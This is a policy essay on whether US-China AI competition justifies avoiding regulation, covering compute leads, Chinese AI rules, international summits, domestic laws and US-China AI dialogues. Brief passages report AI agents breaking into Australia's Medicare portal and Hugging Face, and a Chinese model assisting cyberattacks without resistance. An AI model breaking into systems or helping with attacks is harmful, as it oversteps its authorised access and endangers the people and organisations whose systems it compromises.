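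Estimates of the American advantage in computing power vary, partly because they count different things. Epoch calculates that 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10% to China, a ratio of about seven to one. The larger estimate of 16 to one compares only the top laboratories. Parrack also considers two possibilities, either of which could make a slowdown much riskier: China could pool its chips in one project while American companies keep theirs apart, or export controls could fail.

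All of this concerns rules that slow development. Accident reports and audits use up hardly any of the lead.

### When is a lead big enough?

Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, noticed that people in Washington wanted a bigger lead over China before they would feel comfortable with pacing. She asked how big it had to be, and nobody had a clear answer. Judging from American policy, she thinks the implicit answer is "the larger, the better". If so, no lead will ever be large enough, and people can always object to regulation or a slowdown by saying that the United States must get further ahead first.

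She attributes this to what she calls the "but China" bundle, a set of beliefs about Chinese advantages that make the measured lead feel unsafe. One is that China is winning the competition for talent. But of 100 Chinese-origin researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still there in 2025. Chinese laboratories pay roughly an eighth as much as American ones, and DeepSeek had a twentieth of Anthropic's staff at the end of 2025.

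China also generates about twice as much electricity as the United States. But Qian points out that industry uses almost two-thirds of it, and that electricity is of limited use without advanced chips, which China lacks. Laboratories in both countries train mostly on the same Western web pages, because only about 1.1% of the web is in Chinese. Progress also increasingly depends on later stages of training, which need specialised data. Qian cites an estimate that these stages took about 5% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined computing power in early 2024 and should take 55% by late 2026. Chinese laboratories still buy some of this specialised data.

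Qian's point about chips is much stronger than her points about staff and electricity, because it explains why extra engineers and power stations wouldn't quickly lead to better models. A slowdown of a year or so might end before China could make enough chips of its own. But a company that comes within months of Anthropic with a twentieth of the staff must be using its staff very well. Qian also says that China has less electricity per person, but a data centre needs spare power nearby, whatever the average household uses.

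Her question is also a good test of the argument. Anyone who says that the United States must get further ahead before it regulates should be able to say how far, because refusing to name a figure amounts to opposing regulation at any lead. A specific answer, such as 12 months, can turn out to be right or wrong about the rules that such a lead would allow.

### What the benchmarks leave out

Other writers think the benchmarks overstate American strength in AI. Bauschard (*The Race to What?*, 2026) agrees with Amodei that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but asks why model capabilities should count for more than manufacturing, energy, engineers and deployment. China accounted for 54% of the world's industrial robot installations in 2024, according to CIW. A country with slightly worse models but far more robots might benefit more from AI.

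China also received 74.2% of the AI patents granted worldwide that year, though American patents attract more than half of all citations. Private investors put US$285.9 billion into American AI in 2025 and US$12.4 billion into Chinese AI. Stanford warns that the Chinese figure leaves out state funds, which invested an estimated US$184 billion in AI firms between 2000 and 2023.

Price also matters, because many businesses would take a good, cheap model over the best one. DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper than a comparable small OpenAI model in five of CAISI's seven tests. If most of the world builds on Chinese models, China may gain influence even if its models are never the best.

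A safety rule for frontier developers doesn't change the number of robots in American factories. If manufacturing and adoption matter most, the United States gives up less by using a few months of its frontier lead for safety. Qian describes the fear that the frontier is the only advantage the United States has, so it can't risk losing it. The case for racing is strongest if the frontier decides everything, and in that case benchmarks are the right thing to measure.

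### Does China regulate less?

The Eco-Business opinion piece *US tech leaders are urgently calling for rules on AI* says that China already has an extensive framework for regulating AI risks. People who warn that rules would help China often assume that Chinese companies face few rules, which the piece disputes.

The central rules are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023. Anyone who offers such a service to the Chinese public must use lawfully obtained training data, protect users' personal information and stop the service from producing illegal content, including anything that incites people to overthrow the socialist system. If the service could influence public opinion, the provider must also carry out a security assessment and register its algorithm with the authorities. Since September 2025, a separate rule has required providers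 to label AI-generated text, images, sound and video.

A 2024 technical standard requires a provider to have a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. Its model must refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of a set it should answer. The 5% limit prevents a provider from passing with a model that refuses everything.

The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, enforces most of these duties. It had registered 302 generative AI services by the end of 2024. It can order a provider to correct a fault or suspend a service, and other laws on data and cybersecurity allow fines. In the first stage of a 2025 campaign, it reported taking action against more than 3,500 AI products. China regulates public chatbots more than the United States does, because the United States has no comparable national system for registering them before launch.

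China seems to regulate less on the dangers that worry Amodei. The Interim Measures exempt research and development that a company doesn't offer to the public, so they wouldn't cover an internal agent like the one that broke into Australia's Medicare portal. They were also written mainly to control content, so a Chinese chatbot may refuse a question about a banned political topic but still help a user break into a server. AISI and CAISI found that Kimi K3 helped with cyberattacks without resistance. In one of ten attempts, it completed a simulated attack on a company's network that would take a human expert about 20 hours.

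China's standards and internet authorities have said that AI needs monitoring because it may go beyond human control, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development*. China also published more research papers on responsible AI than the United States in 2025, 812 against 394, but neither the official warnings nor the papers oblige laboratories to do anything.

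China's experience weakens the claim that requiring approval before launch is ruinous. Its labs work under such a requirement and have still come within about seven months of the frontier. They also tend to release models quickly, so approval probably doesn't take long. But we can't tell from China's rules how much limits on training would set labs back.

Beijing has rejected Amodei's plan. Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, reports that China's commerce ministry called his essay "further proof" that the United States wants technological hegemony in AI. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, objected that Amodei accepts the need for China's cooperation while asking Washington to restrict China's access to chips. The Global Times called the plan a "Cold War playbook" and warned that shutting China out would raise the risk of losing control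 of AI, according to NDTV's *Chinese Media Slams Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call As "Cold War Playbook"*.

This was a rejection of one particular offer, in which American companies would slow down a little and China would get fewer chips. It is hard to imagine a Chinese government accepting that, however worried it was about safety. The reaction doesn't show how Beijing would answer a proposal for both countries to slow down equally. In the same commentary that attacked the plan, China Daily said the two countries should cooperate "where neither can manage the consequences alone".

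Some Chinese researchers reason about American companies much as Amodei reasons about China. Zhang (2026), in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, translates a blog post by Liu Shengyu of DeepSeek, who expects AI to program as well as he does within six months or a year. He keeps working on it because other companies would build the same models if he stopped, and because he doesn't want Anthropic to control the most advanced AI.

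### Who uses the argument?

In September 2026, President Trump dismissed calls for a slowdown, saying that the United States was ahead of China and that "whoever wins AI wins". After the release of the Chinese model Kimi K3, the White House adviser David Sacks argued that the country could not risk slowing AI down with excessive regulation. Both men could say this without a commercial motive, since a president and his advisers have good reasons to worry about a powerful rival.

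Companies have used the argument too. In a March 2025 submission on the government's AI plan, OpenAI told the White House that the American lead over China was "not wide and is narrowing". It asked for federal protection from the many AI bills in state legislatures. It also argued that American developers needed the freedom to train on copyrighted works, because Chinese developers would use them anyway. That freedom would certainly have saved OpenAI money and had little to do with catastrophic risk.

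The argument now also attracts election funding. Leading the Future, a political fund whose backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments and reported raising $125 million by the end of that year. It opposes state AI laws that it considers burdensome, and it named Chinese superiority in AI as one of the things it wanted to prevent. On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, a group that supports AI safeguards.

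The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, argues that talk of an "arms race" protects these companies from rules by making any demand for accountability seem harmful to the nation. It says the industry has used the idea this way since the mid-2010s. Opponents of a federal privacy law, antitrust reforms in 2022 and an AI accountability bill all cited competition with China, although none of these proposals would have paused the training of a model.

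Werner (2024), in *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable*, adds that talk of an AI race may cause one. If American companies tell Washington that whoever leads in AI will dominate the world, Chinese leaders hear it too and have a strong reason to spend more on catching up. That spending then seems to prove the companies right. Werner put China about a year behind in 2024. The gap looks smaller now, though better Chinese engineering and copying could explain that without any influence from American rhetoric.

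When a company benefits from an argument, that is a reason to check whether the company applies it consistently, though the argument may still be true. A company that cared most about the US lead over China would welcome limits on selling chips there, yet AI Now reports that Nvidia and Oracle were deeply unhappy with the limits because they closed off a large market. Amodei is more consistent, since he supports the limits and also accepts rules for his own company, Anthropic. But Anthropic competes with Chinese open-weight models, as Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out, so restrictions on China would help its business too.

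In 2026 some companies began asking for rules. OpenAI called for mandatory national regulation in September. A few days later its chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed with Amodei that the industry needed to pace the frontier, and Elon Musk endorsed the essay. Amodei links his proposal to the open letter "Pacing the Frontier". Warnings from two Anthropic researchers that AI could lead to human extinction also prompted members of Congress to ask for new rules.

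The companies making these requests may also benefit from regulation. A single national law might replace stricter state laws, and large companies can pay for compliance more easily than smaller competitors. China Daily suspects the three companies of trying to win favourable policies at home and keep investors interested. Still, a company that expected any rule to let China win would be unlikely to ask its own government for one. The requests suggest that the people who run these laboratories think their lead is large enough to allow some regulation.

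### What do voters want?

Americans seem to prefer safety to speed in AI development when asked to choose. Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank that focuses on competition with China, surveyed 3,128 American adults in April and May 2025. Eighty percent preferred keeping rules for AI safety and data security, even if AI developed more slowly, while 9% preferred developing AI as quickly as possible, even if that meant fewer rules.

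In a 2024 poll, the AI Policy Institute, which favours regulation, asked whether the United States should take a controlled approach to AI or move as fast as possible to be the first country with extremely powerful AI. About three-quarters of both Republicans and Democrats chose the controlled approach.

The wording of both polls makes caution easy to support. Respondents weren't asked to suppose that China would overtake the United States as a result, which is what opponents of regulation predict, and "controlled" is a more attractive word than "fast". Most people also haven't thought much about the question, and an election campaign about China could change their minds. A better poll would tell respondents the size of the lead and ask how many months of it they would give up for safety.

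## How has fear of over-regulation shaped international talks?

The fear of falling behind affects which international agreements governments will sign, as well as which rules they impose at home. This fear was already present in November 2023, when the United Kingdom held the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park and most governments still talked openly about catastrophe.

### Bletchley and Seoul

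All 28 countries at the Bletchley summit, including the United States and China, accepted *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023), as did the European Union. They warned that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and agreed that many AI risks are "inherently international in nature". But they also agreed that countries should consider a "pro-innovation and proportionate" approach to regulation and that their policies might differ with national circumstances, so a government could sign without promising to regulate anyone.

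The next day, a smaller group discussed the more practical matter of testing new models. According to the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), this group consisted of ten countries, the EU and ten companies, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. China wasn't part of it. The less demanding text had wider support, as in most AI talks since.

At the second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, ten countries and the EU signed a leaders' declaration for "safe, innovative and inclusive" AI. Ministers from 27 countries and the EU then agreed to work on thresholds, the capability levels at which a model would pose severe risks without safeguards. China attended the ministers' meeting but did not join their statement, and it does not seem to have publicly explained why.

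Companies made the most specific promises in Seoul. Sixteen of them, including Zhipu AI of China, said they would publish risk thresholds for their own models and would not develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below those thresholds. This suited governments worried about over-regulation, because each company would set its own limits and no official could punish it for exceeding them.

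Governments were cautious even when they agreed to binding rules. In September 2024, the Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation with 46 member states, opened a treaty on AI for signature. The United States under President Biden was among the first to sign, but it had sought exemptions for private companies, according to *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* (Kraus, 2025). Even without exemptions, the treaty would probably not have restrained frontier developers much, because it deals mainly with human rights and democracy.

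### Two refusals in Paris

France held the third summit in Paris in February 2025 and named it the AI Action Summit. Its statement called for AI that is open, inclusive, ethical and sustainable, and contained little about catastrophic risk. About 60 countries signed, including China and India, but the United States and the United Kingdom refused.

The British government said it refused to sign because the statement lacked practical clarity about global governance and did not deal well enough with the harder questions about national security, though it agreed with much of the text. This amounts to complaining that the text was too weak, whereas people often assume that Britain and the United States both refused because they feared regulation. The prime minister's spokesman also denied that Britain was following the United States. Britain signed separate agreements in Paris on cybersecurity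 and on making AI environmentally sustainable. A few days later it renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, which fits its stated concern with security.

This explanation is open to some doubt. Chatham House, a research institute in London, observes that the Labour government had promised to regulate AI but focused on attracting American investment and aligning Britain's business environment with America's. Still, the Paris statement was not binding, so signing it would have placed no obligations on British companies. If the government had an unstated motive, it is more likely that it wanted to stay close to Washington than that it feared anything in the text.

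The American reasons are easier to find because Vice President JD Vance gave a speech at the summit. He said, "I'm not here this morning to talk about AI safety" (Nover, 2025, *JD Vance preaches innovation above all*), and that he had come to talk about AI opportunity instead. Adamson and Madhani (2025) of the Associated Press described the speech as a rebuke to European efforts to curb AI's risks and a sign of a widening three-way rift over the technology.

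### The American case

Vance mainly argued that AI was just starting to transform the economy, and that restricting it at this stage would mean "paralyzing one of the most promising technologies we have seen in generations". Nobody can point to the medicines or businesses that a premature rule prevented, so officials may not notice the damage it does.

Kraus reports that he also criticised the EU's GDPR, under which authorities have imposed penalties of up to $1.3 billion, and its Digital Services Act, which covers illegal content and other dangers on online platforms. In the same speech, he warned that large companies that ask for safety rules may want them to protect themselves from smaller competitors. He wanted to keep AI free of "ideological bias". Some Republicans suspect that "AI safety" is a polite name for left-wing policy on subjects such as race and misinformation.

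The R Street Institute, an American free-market think tank, welcomed the speech. Its article *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* praised Vance for defending "permissionless innovation", the principle that people should be free to try a new technology without first getting official approval. Under the opposite principle, precaution, the developer must first show that the technology is safe.

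Kraus disagrees with Vance overall but offers a good argument for waiting. A government might require one round of tests between a model's training and its release. If later models keep learning while people use them, those tests would miss whatever the models learn after release. An international rule is harder to correct than a national one because every country that accepted it has to accept the change too.

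The United States also has a particular reason to be wary of global rules, because it has about three-quarters of the world's AI computing power. If a worldwide safety rule cost developers money in proportion to their computing power, American companies would pay about three-quarters of the total, while Americans are only about 4% of the people it would protect. Americans have more property at risk than that 4% suggests, but American companies would still be paying for much of other countries' safety. Chatham House adds that the United States has no incentive to restrict its AI industry through an international agreement when it can regulate the industry itself.

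That last point is persuasive about American models, but it doesn't apply to Chinese ones, because the United States can get China to restrict those only by negotiating. Even Vance asked for "international regulatory regimes" that would foster AI rather than strangle it.

### The G7 and New Delhi

In June 2025 the leaders of the G7, a group of seven rich democracies, met in Alberta, Canada, and issued a statement on AI and prosperity. Kraus points out that the word "safety" appears in it "exactly zero times". The statement also left out specific dangers, including fraud with faked videos and AI help with biological weapons. The main concerns it raised were the strain on power grids and the risk that some people would miss out on the technology.

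The same group had taken a very different approach in 2023, when its Hiroshima AI Process led to a voluntary code for companies that develop advanced AI. The code recommended testing models for biological dangers and for the ability to copy themselves.

None of the seven refused the 2025 statement. Kraus suggests that foreign leaders trying to calm relations with Trump had become reluctant to press for AI policies he disliked. Canada, the host, had especially good reason to be careful because Trump had imposed tariffs on it and talked of annexing it. If Kraus is right, some governments gave up language on safety without changing their minds about the risks.

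The fourth summit, in New Delhi in February 2026, was called the AI Impact Summit. More than 80 countries endorsed its declaration, including the United States, the United Kingdom and China. The declaration called for AI that is "secure, trustworthy and robust" and listed several voluntary projects, such as a charter on spreading access to AI.

The day before the declaration came out, the White House technology adviser Michael Kratsios told the summit that the United States totally rejected global governance of AI, objecting to bureaucracy and central control. The administration could still sign the declaration because the declaration created neither. With American support, it attracted more signatures than the Paris statement, but it did not require any frontier developer to do anything differently.

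### The United Nations

The summits had invited only some countries, but every United Nations member has a vote in the General Assembly. In March 2024, the Assembly adopted its first major resolution on AI without opposition. The Biden administration had proposed it, and China supported it.

In August 2025, the UN General Assembly agreed to create two bodies, neither of which can make rules. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts who assess research on the technology's risks and benefits. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a yearly meeting for governments and others, and the Assembly set the first one for Geneva in July 2026. The panel's reports must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so the panel may inform governments but not tell them what to do. It also cannot study military uses of AI.

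The Trump administration opposed even this. At a Security Council debate in September 2025, Kratsios rejected attempts by international bodies to assert "centralized control" over AI. In February 2026, the General Assembly voted 117 to 2 to appoint the panel's members, with only the United States and Paraguay against. The American delegate called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate.

The panel is not allowed to recommend rules, so it can hardly slow companies down. The Trump administration may fear that the panel's reports will make rules more likely later, as the UN climate panel's reports helped lead to climate agreements. But distrust of the UN is a simpler explanation for the vote, since the administration signed the New Delhi declaration at around the same time, and that declaration also called for trustworthy AI.

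In September 2026, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic briefed the UN Security Council on the risks of AI, the Associated Press reported. The council can adopt decisions that bind every UN member, so in principle it could do much more than the panel. But the United States and China each have a veto, so a binding limit on frontier AI would need both of them to accept it.

Chatham House identifies a wider difficulty with the UN's search for consensus. If a text needs everyone's agreement, it can be only as strong as the least willing government will accept. If nine of ten countries would accept a duty to report accidents but the tenth would accept only a promise to discuss them, the text that all ten adopt will contain only the promise. Anyone reading only that text might conclude that no country wanted the duty.

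### How APEC lost the word "AI"

The APEC summit of November 2026 is a good case for studying how a text gets weaker, because China's proposal became public before the leaders adopted anything. Three days before the leaders' main meeting, senior officials discussed a Chinese draft on "the digital economy, AI and human well-being", according to the Egyptian site El Balad's *أبيك" يشدد على الاستخدام الآمن والموثوق للذكاء الاصطناعي لدعم النمو الشامل* (2026). The draft encouraged the use of AI in health care, education and energy. It also called for safe and trusted development of AI, according to EconoTimes' *China’s APEC AI Proposal Puts Safety and Digital Access on Summit Agenda* (2026).

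This proposal was hardly radical, because APEC members had already backed "the secure development and deployment of AI" at a forum in July (APEC, 2026). On 17 November, the Chinese official chairing the talks said members had reached an important consensus on AI, according to CNA's *APEC focuses on safe, responsible AI use, China's ex-UN envoy says*.

The leaders adopted a statement on "digital and emerging technologies" for employment and prosperity. That phrase occurs 14 times in the body of the text published by APEC (2026), while "AI" occurs only in the name of an initiative from the year before. "Safety" occurs once, in a passage about occupational safety and health. Some of the wording, such as "the digital and emerging technologies transition", is so clumsy that the drafters may have replaced "AI" with the longer phrase throughout the Chinese draft.

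The summit's main document, the Shenzhen Outlook, is no firmer. ABC Color's *Seguridad energética o cadenas de suministro, las claves de la cumbre* (2026) reports that observers had expected China to push for AI regulation, but on this subject the leaders only commended APEC's efforts to advance discussion. TASS's *APEC to combat online fraud and AI-enabled crime* quotes a passage in which the leaders did encourage members to address "deliberate misuse of digital and emerging technologies for malicious purposes".

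Fear of regulation may not be the whole explanation. Taiwan's delegation said on the eve of the leaders' agreement that members were still arguing over words, including "AI" and "SI", the Trump administration's preferred term. According to UDN's *APEC「深圳展望」出爐 提供應鏈韌性、AI合作等方向* (2026), the delegation also warned against seeing the dispute as simply the United States against China, and said that APEC members often negotiate until the last moment. A phrase that avoids both terms would be a natural compromise.

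A dispute over the name doesn't explain why the call for safe development also disappeared, since the drafters could have asked for the safe development of "digital and emerging technologies". Presumably some member objected to the call or wanted something else in its place, but no public record shows which member.

Trump's speech in Shenzhen makes the United States look like the main source of the fear of over-regulation. He told the leaders that SI was "almost completely good", but had "some bad elements" that needed careful management, according to Hürriyet Daily News (2026). He also rejected "globalist regulation" and anything else that would "control and stifle" the technology. Trump has repeatedly warned that international governance could hold the United States back in its race with China. The Daily Jagran (2026) quotes him as saying that Americans had invented SI and that he did not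 want to destroy its "tremendous potential".

Vance had asked in Paris for the right kind of international rules, but 21 months later, in Shenzhen, Trump ruled out any. The American position seems to have hardened even though the evidence that AI could cause trouble abroad had become much stronger. The administration did agree to an incident channel with China during that time, so it objects less to discussing the dangers than to letting a large group of countries write rules about them.

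The United States had previously agreed with other APEC members on a text about AI when the subject was growth. In 2025, when South Korea was host, APEC leaders adopted an initiative that mentioned AI throughout and presented it as a source of productivity and "improved competitiveness".

### China's case for global rules

China has presented itself as the country that wants everyone to have a say in AI governance. *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership* (Wong and Fedasiuk, 2026) lists China's 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative, its 2024 plan to help other countries build AI skills and its 2025 Global AI Governance Action Plan. Xi proposed his World AI Cooperation Organisation to APEC's leaders in 2025, according to GDN Online.

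The Chinese argument is mostly about fairness. In July 2026, Xi told a conference in Shanghai that AI should not be "a solo performance by a single country" and that unequal access could create "new historical injustices", The Daily Jagran reports. He offered to help developing countries build up their own AI. At a later New Delhi summit of the BRICS, a group of large emerging economies, he proposed a shared open-source AI community and a common cloud platform.

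Wong and Fedasiuk think this diplomacy will help Chinese companies and hurt American ones. If a country bases its rules on China's, Chinese models will already comply and can enter its market cheaply. An American company would have to change its model, and some changes would be politically embarrassing. For instance, a safety benchmark from a Chinese government think tank covers "sensitive politics", including questions about territorial sovereignty. An American company that adjusted its model to pass might have to explain to Congress why its chatbot gives Beijing's position on Taiwan.

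Their mechanism is plausible, and the EU benefits from a similar one when other countries copy its laws. But it fits some Chinese proposals much better than others. A shared benchmark could favour Chinese firms, whereas a general call for safe AI, like the one in the APEC draft, gives them no obvious advantage. Wong and Fedasiuk also accept that China's engagement may be more show than substance, but think it wins goodwill anyway.

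A better criticism is that China's proposals would not restrain its own laboratories. Chatham House says China cannot accept inspections that give outsiders access to confidential model weights and training processes. Beijing can therefore support global governance without much risk to its developers. Its case would be far stronger if it offered to let foreign experts test DeepSeek's next model before release.

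Wong and Fedasiuk want the United States to help write the rules rather than stay away, because other countries will adopt some anyway. Even if the United States skips talks at the UN, countries in Africa and Asia can adopt Chinese standards. This is a strong objection to Trump's approach, and it comes from people who share his aim of keeping the United States ahead.

### What other countries wanted

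Most countries have no frontier AI developer and little influence over the countries that do. In *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), a UN advisory body examined seven prominent international AI initiatives outside the UN and found that 118 countries belonged to none of them. The new UN bodies gave these countries a place to speak and gave some of their scientists seats on the panel.

Chatham House finds that developing countries often put access to infrastructure, training data and computing power ahead of writing their own AI rules. Since they depend on the United States or China for the technology, they have reason not to annoy either. India prefers flexible governance that adapts to local needs over strict, uniform international rules.

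Developing countries have obtained supportive language more easily than money. The Bletchley signatories promised to help close the digital divide, and later texts included the same promise. In New Delhi the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, asked for a $3 billion fund to help developing countries with skills, data and affordable computing power. Chatham House cites an industry estimate that the largest cloud companies would invest $527 billion in 2026, or about $3 billion every two days.

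A smaller group wants restraint, including the countries behind the Finnish and Norwegian call to control frontier models. But they have little to offer the United States in return for a limit, and their call doesn't bind any developer.

### Laws at home

Many of the laws that governments have delayed or attacked in the name of competitiveness also affect foreign companies. Several have little to do with dangerous models, although these laws are often described as AI safety rules.

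| Law or proposal | What happened | What it is mainly about |
|---|---|---|
| EU duties for high-risk AI systems | Postponed in 2026 | Safety and rights when AI is used in hiring, lending, products and the like |
| EU duties for the most capable general-purpose models | Kept | Severe risks from frontier AI |
| EU liability directive for AI | Withdrawn in 2025 | Compensation for people harmed by AI |
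| British law on the most powerful models | Promised in 2024, not introduced | Frontier safety |
| GDPR | Criticised by Vance | Privacy |
| Digital Services Act | Criticised by Vance | Illegal content and other risks on online platforms |
| Digital services taxes | Met with American tariff threats | Revenue from large technology companies |

The EU AI Act's duties for high-risk AI were due to start in August 2026. According to The National Law Review, an amendment that came into force days earlier postponed most of them to 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products to 2 August 2028. The Commission wanted the delay to reduce the burden on European companies, and because the technical standards that companies needed to comply were late. The late standards might have led even a government with no fear of foreign competition to postpone the duties.

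The delay hurts people who are treated unfairly by badly designed hiring or lending systems, but it has little effect on the risk of a rogue AI agent or a biological weapon. The EU did not postpone its separate duties for frontier developers, which include assessing severe risks and reporting serious incidents. It also added bans on AI-generated intimate images of people who haven't consented and on child sexual abuse material. Calling the postponement a retreat from AI safety therefore overstates it, at least for catastrophic risks.

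The United Kingdom is a clearer case. Before the 2024 election, Labour promised binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful models. The government has not introduced a bill, and its September 2026 update on AI policy didn't list one. A week later, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI law and a single regulator. Such a law could affect foreign companies that sell in Britain and Google DeepMind, which is based in London. Without one, Britain's AI Security Institute depends on developers' willingness to share their models.

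The United States pressures other countries over a wide range of digital laws. In February 2025, Trump threatened tariffs against countries whose digital taxes or rules harmed American companies. The following month, his trade representative's annual list of foreign trade barriers focused more on digital rules than the previous one had. In June, Canada dropped its digital services tax, which was unrelated to AI safety, two days after Trump broke off trade talks over it.

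This pressure could still affect safety rules. Kraus reports that the administration lobbied against implementing the EU's AI Act. When the administration renamed the American AI Safety Institute in 2025, it also told the institute to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". The American experts best able to help other countries test models now have to watch for foreign rules that might burden American developers. A small country considering a law on frontier AI can't be sure that Washington would respond less harshly to it than to a tax.

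### Why did the texts get weaker?

Fear of losing to competitors explains quite well why governments avoided binding duties from the start, but it explains less well why they stopped mentioning the dangers, since mentioning them puts no burden on companies.

France is the best evidence that competitiveness matters, because it changed its position under the same president. In 2022 it proposed extending the EU's AI Act to general-purpose models. About 18 months later, it joined Germany and Italy in opposing binding rules for them. In between, ChatGPT had appeared and the French start-up Mistral had raised €105 million. One of Mistral's founders, a former French minister, warned that the costs of compliance "could kill Mistral". France's shift came well before Trump returned to office, so he can't have caused it.

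The change of government probably did more than rivalry with China to make the United States reject international texts on AI. Biden was also competing with China and expanded the controls on chip exports, yet his administration signed the Bletchley Declaration, supported the UN's first resolution on AI and agreed with Xi to limit AI's role in nuclear decisions. If rivalry alone made American governments reject such texts, Biden would have rejected them too.

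The comparison isn't perfect, because the rivalry also intensified. DeepSeek released its R1 model, which matched some of the best American ones, in the same month that Trump took office. Another president might also have become more cautious about regulation after that, but might not have shared Trump's general dislike of multilateral agreements. In his first term, that dislike led him to leave or start leaving the Paris climate agreement, the World Health Organization and several others.

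Party politics is a weaker explanation for Britain, where the new government had promised stricter rules than the old one and then failed to introduce them. The wish for American investment seems the more likely cause. This is a form of competitiveness, although Britain was competing for American companies' favour rather than trying to overtake them.

Some governments may have stopped repeating the Bletchley warnings because they sincerely doubted that the risks were so serious. Kraus mentions that AI had become visibly useful and profitable by 2025, and that the share of people who expected AI products to do more good than harm had risen by ten percentage points in both France and Germany since 2022. Chatham House says the consequences of failing to govern AI are still poorly understood.

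Doubts about the evidence should have faded in 2026, however. By the time APEC met, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face and an Australian government website, and the heads of two leading developers had warned the Security Council in person. Australia, an APEC member, was planning a law in response to the breach. APEC's leaders still adopted a text with less about AI's dangers than the one 28 countries had accepted at Bletchley three years earlier, when the risks were mostly predictions.

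## What have the United States and China agreed while competing?

The United States and China began to discuss AI's dangers with each other while larger groups of countries were adopting weaker texts on the subject. In 2026 the two countries agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and to set up a channel for serious incidents. American officials say the two also agreed that humans should stay involved in military decisions. None of this is in a treaty, and neither government has published much about how it would work.

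### From Beijing to Shenzhen

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the visit covers Boeing aircraft, beef and rare earths but does not mention AI. A few days later, the Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that the presidents had held "constructive exchanges" on AI, and the South China Morning Post (2026) reported that the two governments would hold a formal dialogue.

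Bessent said the two countries would "set up a protocol" to keep AI models away from nonstate actors, according to the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank. This was a modest start, since neither government wants terrorists or criminals to have powerful models. The summit's main achievement was a Board of Trade for "non-sensitive goods". CFR took that phrase to mean that the hardest subjects, including AI, advanced chips and export controls, would stay "outside the room".

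On 20 September, a few days before Xi arrived in Washington, Bessent met Chinese officials in Manhattan and proposed a system for the two countries to alert each other to AI incidents. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the negotiators kept chip export controls out of it. China's commerce ministry said the two sides had held their first dialogue on AI during that month's trade talks, according to *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (Global Times, 2026).

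After the presidents met, the White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", which would next meet by November, and a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) notes that it wasn't clear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel. The two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

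In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said the United States wanted to use the dialogue to exchange methods for testing models and to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", The Straits Times reports. For example, if an American company's AI agent accidentally broke into a Chinese power company, Beijing might mistake it for an attack by the US government. A prompt warning could prevent retaliation. Bessent also said the two countries should have no illusions about their differences.

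Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), Trump told reporters the next day that they would create "joint guardrails" for AI, but he gave no details. In September he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. He now seems willing to accept some if he negotiates them with Xi alone, even though he had just rejected "globalist regulation" in his speech to APEC.

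### American and Chinese accounts

The two governments' accounts agree most closely about September.

| Meeting | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing, May | No mention of AI in the White House fact sheet | "Constructive exchanges" on AI and a dialogue between governments |
| Washington, September | A dialogue on the "risks and benefits" of SI, and a channel for SI incidents | A dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, and a channel for AI incidents |
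| Shenzhen, November | Humans involved in military decisions, and "joint guardrails" | Closer coordination on safety risks, and AI always under human control |

The White House said in September that both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence". Chinese officials have kept using "artificial intelligence", and the summary of the September agreement in Caixin, a Chinese business publication, uses the same term. The difference probably doesn't matter much as long as both sides mean the same systems, but it could cause trouble if they had to define which models an agreement covered.

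They disagree more seriously about the United Nations' role in AI governance. On 28 September a reporter asked Guo whether talks with the United States were enough for global AI governance. He answered that China wanted the UN to be the "main channel", according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). If American and Chinese experts agreed on a way to test models, Beijing might want to take it to the UN, but the Trump administration wants to keep the UN out of AI governance.

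The accounts of the Shenzhen meeting agree least. The Global Times (2026) reports that Xi called for AI that "always remains under human control", but this phrase could refer to chatbots as well as missiles. *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, on the Czech site Centrum.cz, reports that the Chinese foreign ministry's account mentioned no limits on military systems. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from either side includes the military understanding. Its content is therefore known mainly from what Bessent said on television.

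### What would human involvement mean?

Bessent described the understanding in two ways in the same interview. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes". He then said both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne.

The first version is much stricter. The second would let a general approve an air campaign in which drones choose 500 targets without asking anyone, because a human launched the operation. The first would not, because AI would be making 500 military decisions alone. Centrum.cz similarly asks whether approving a whole operation would be enough, or whether a commander would have to confirm every strike.

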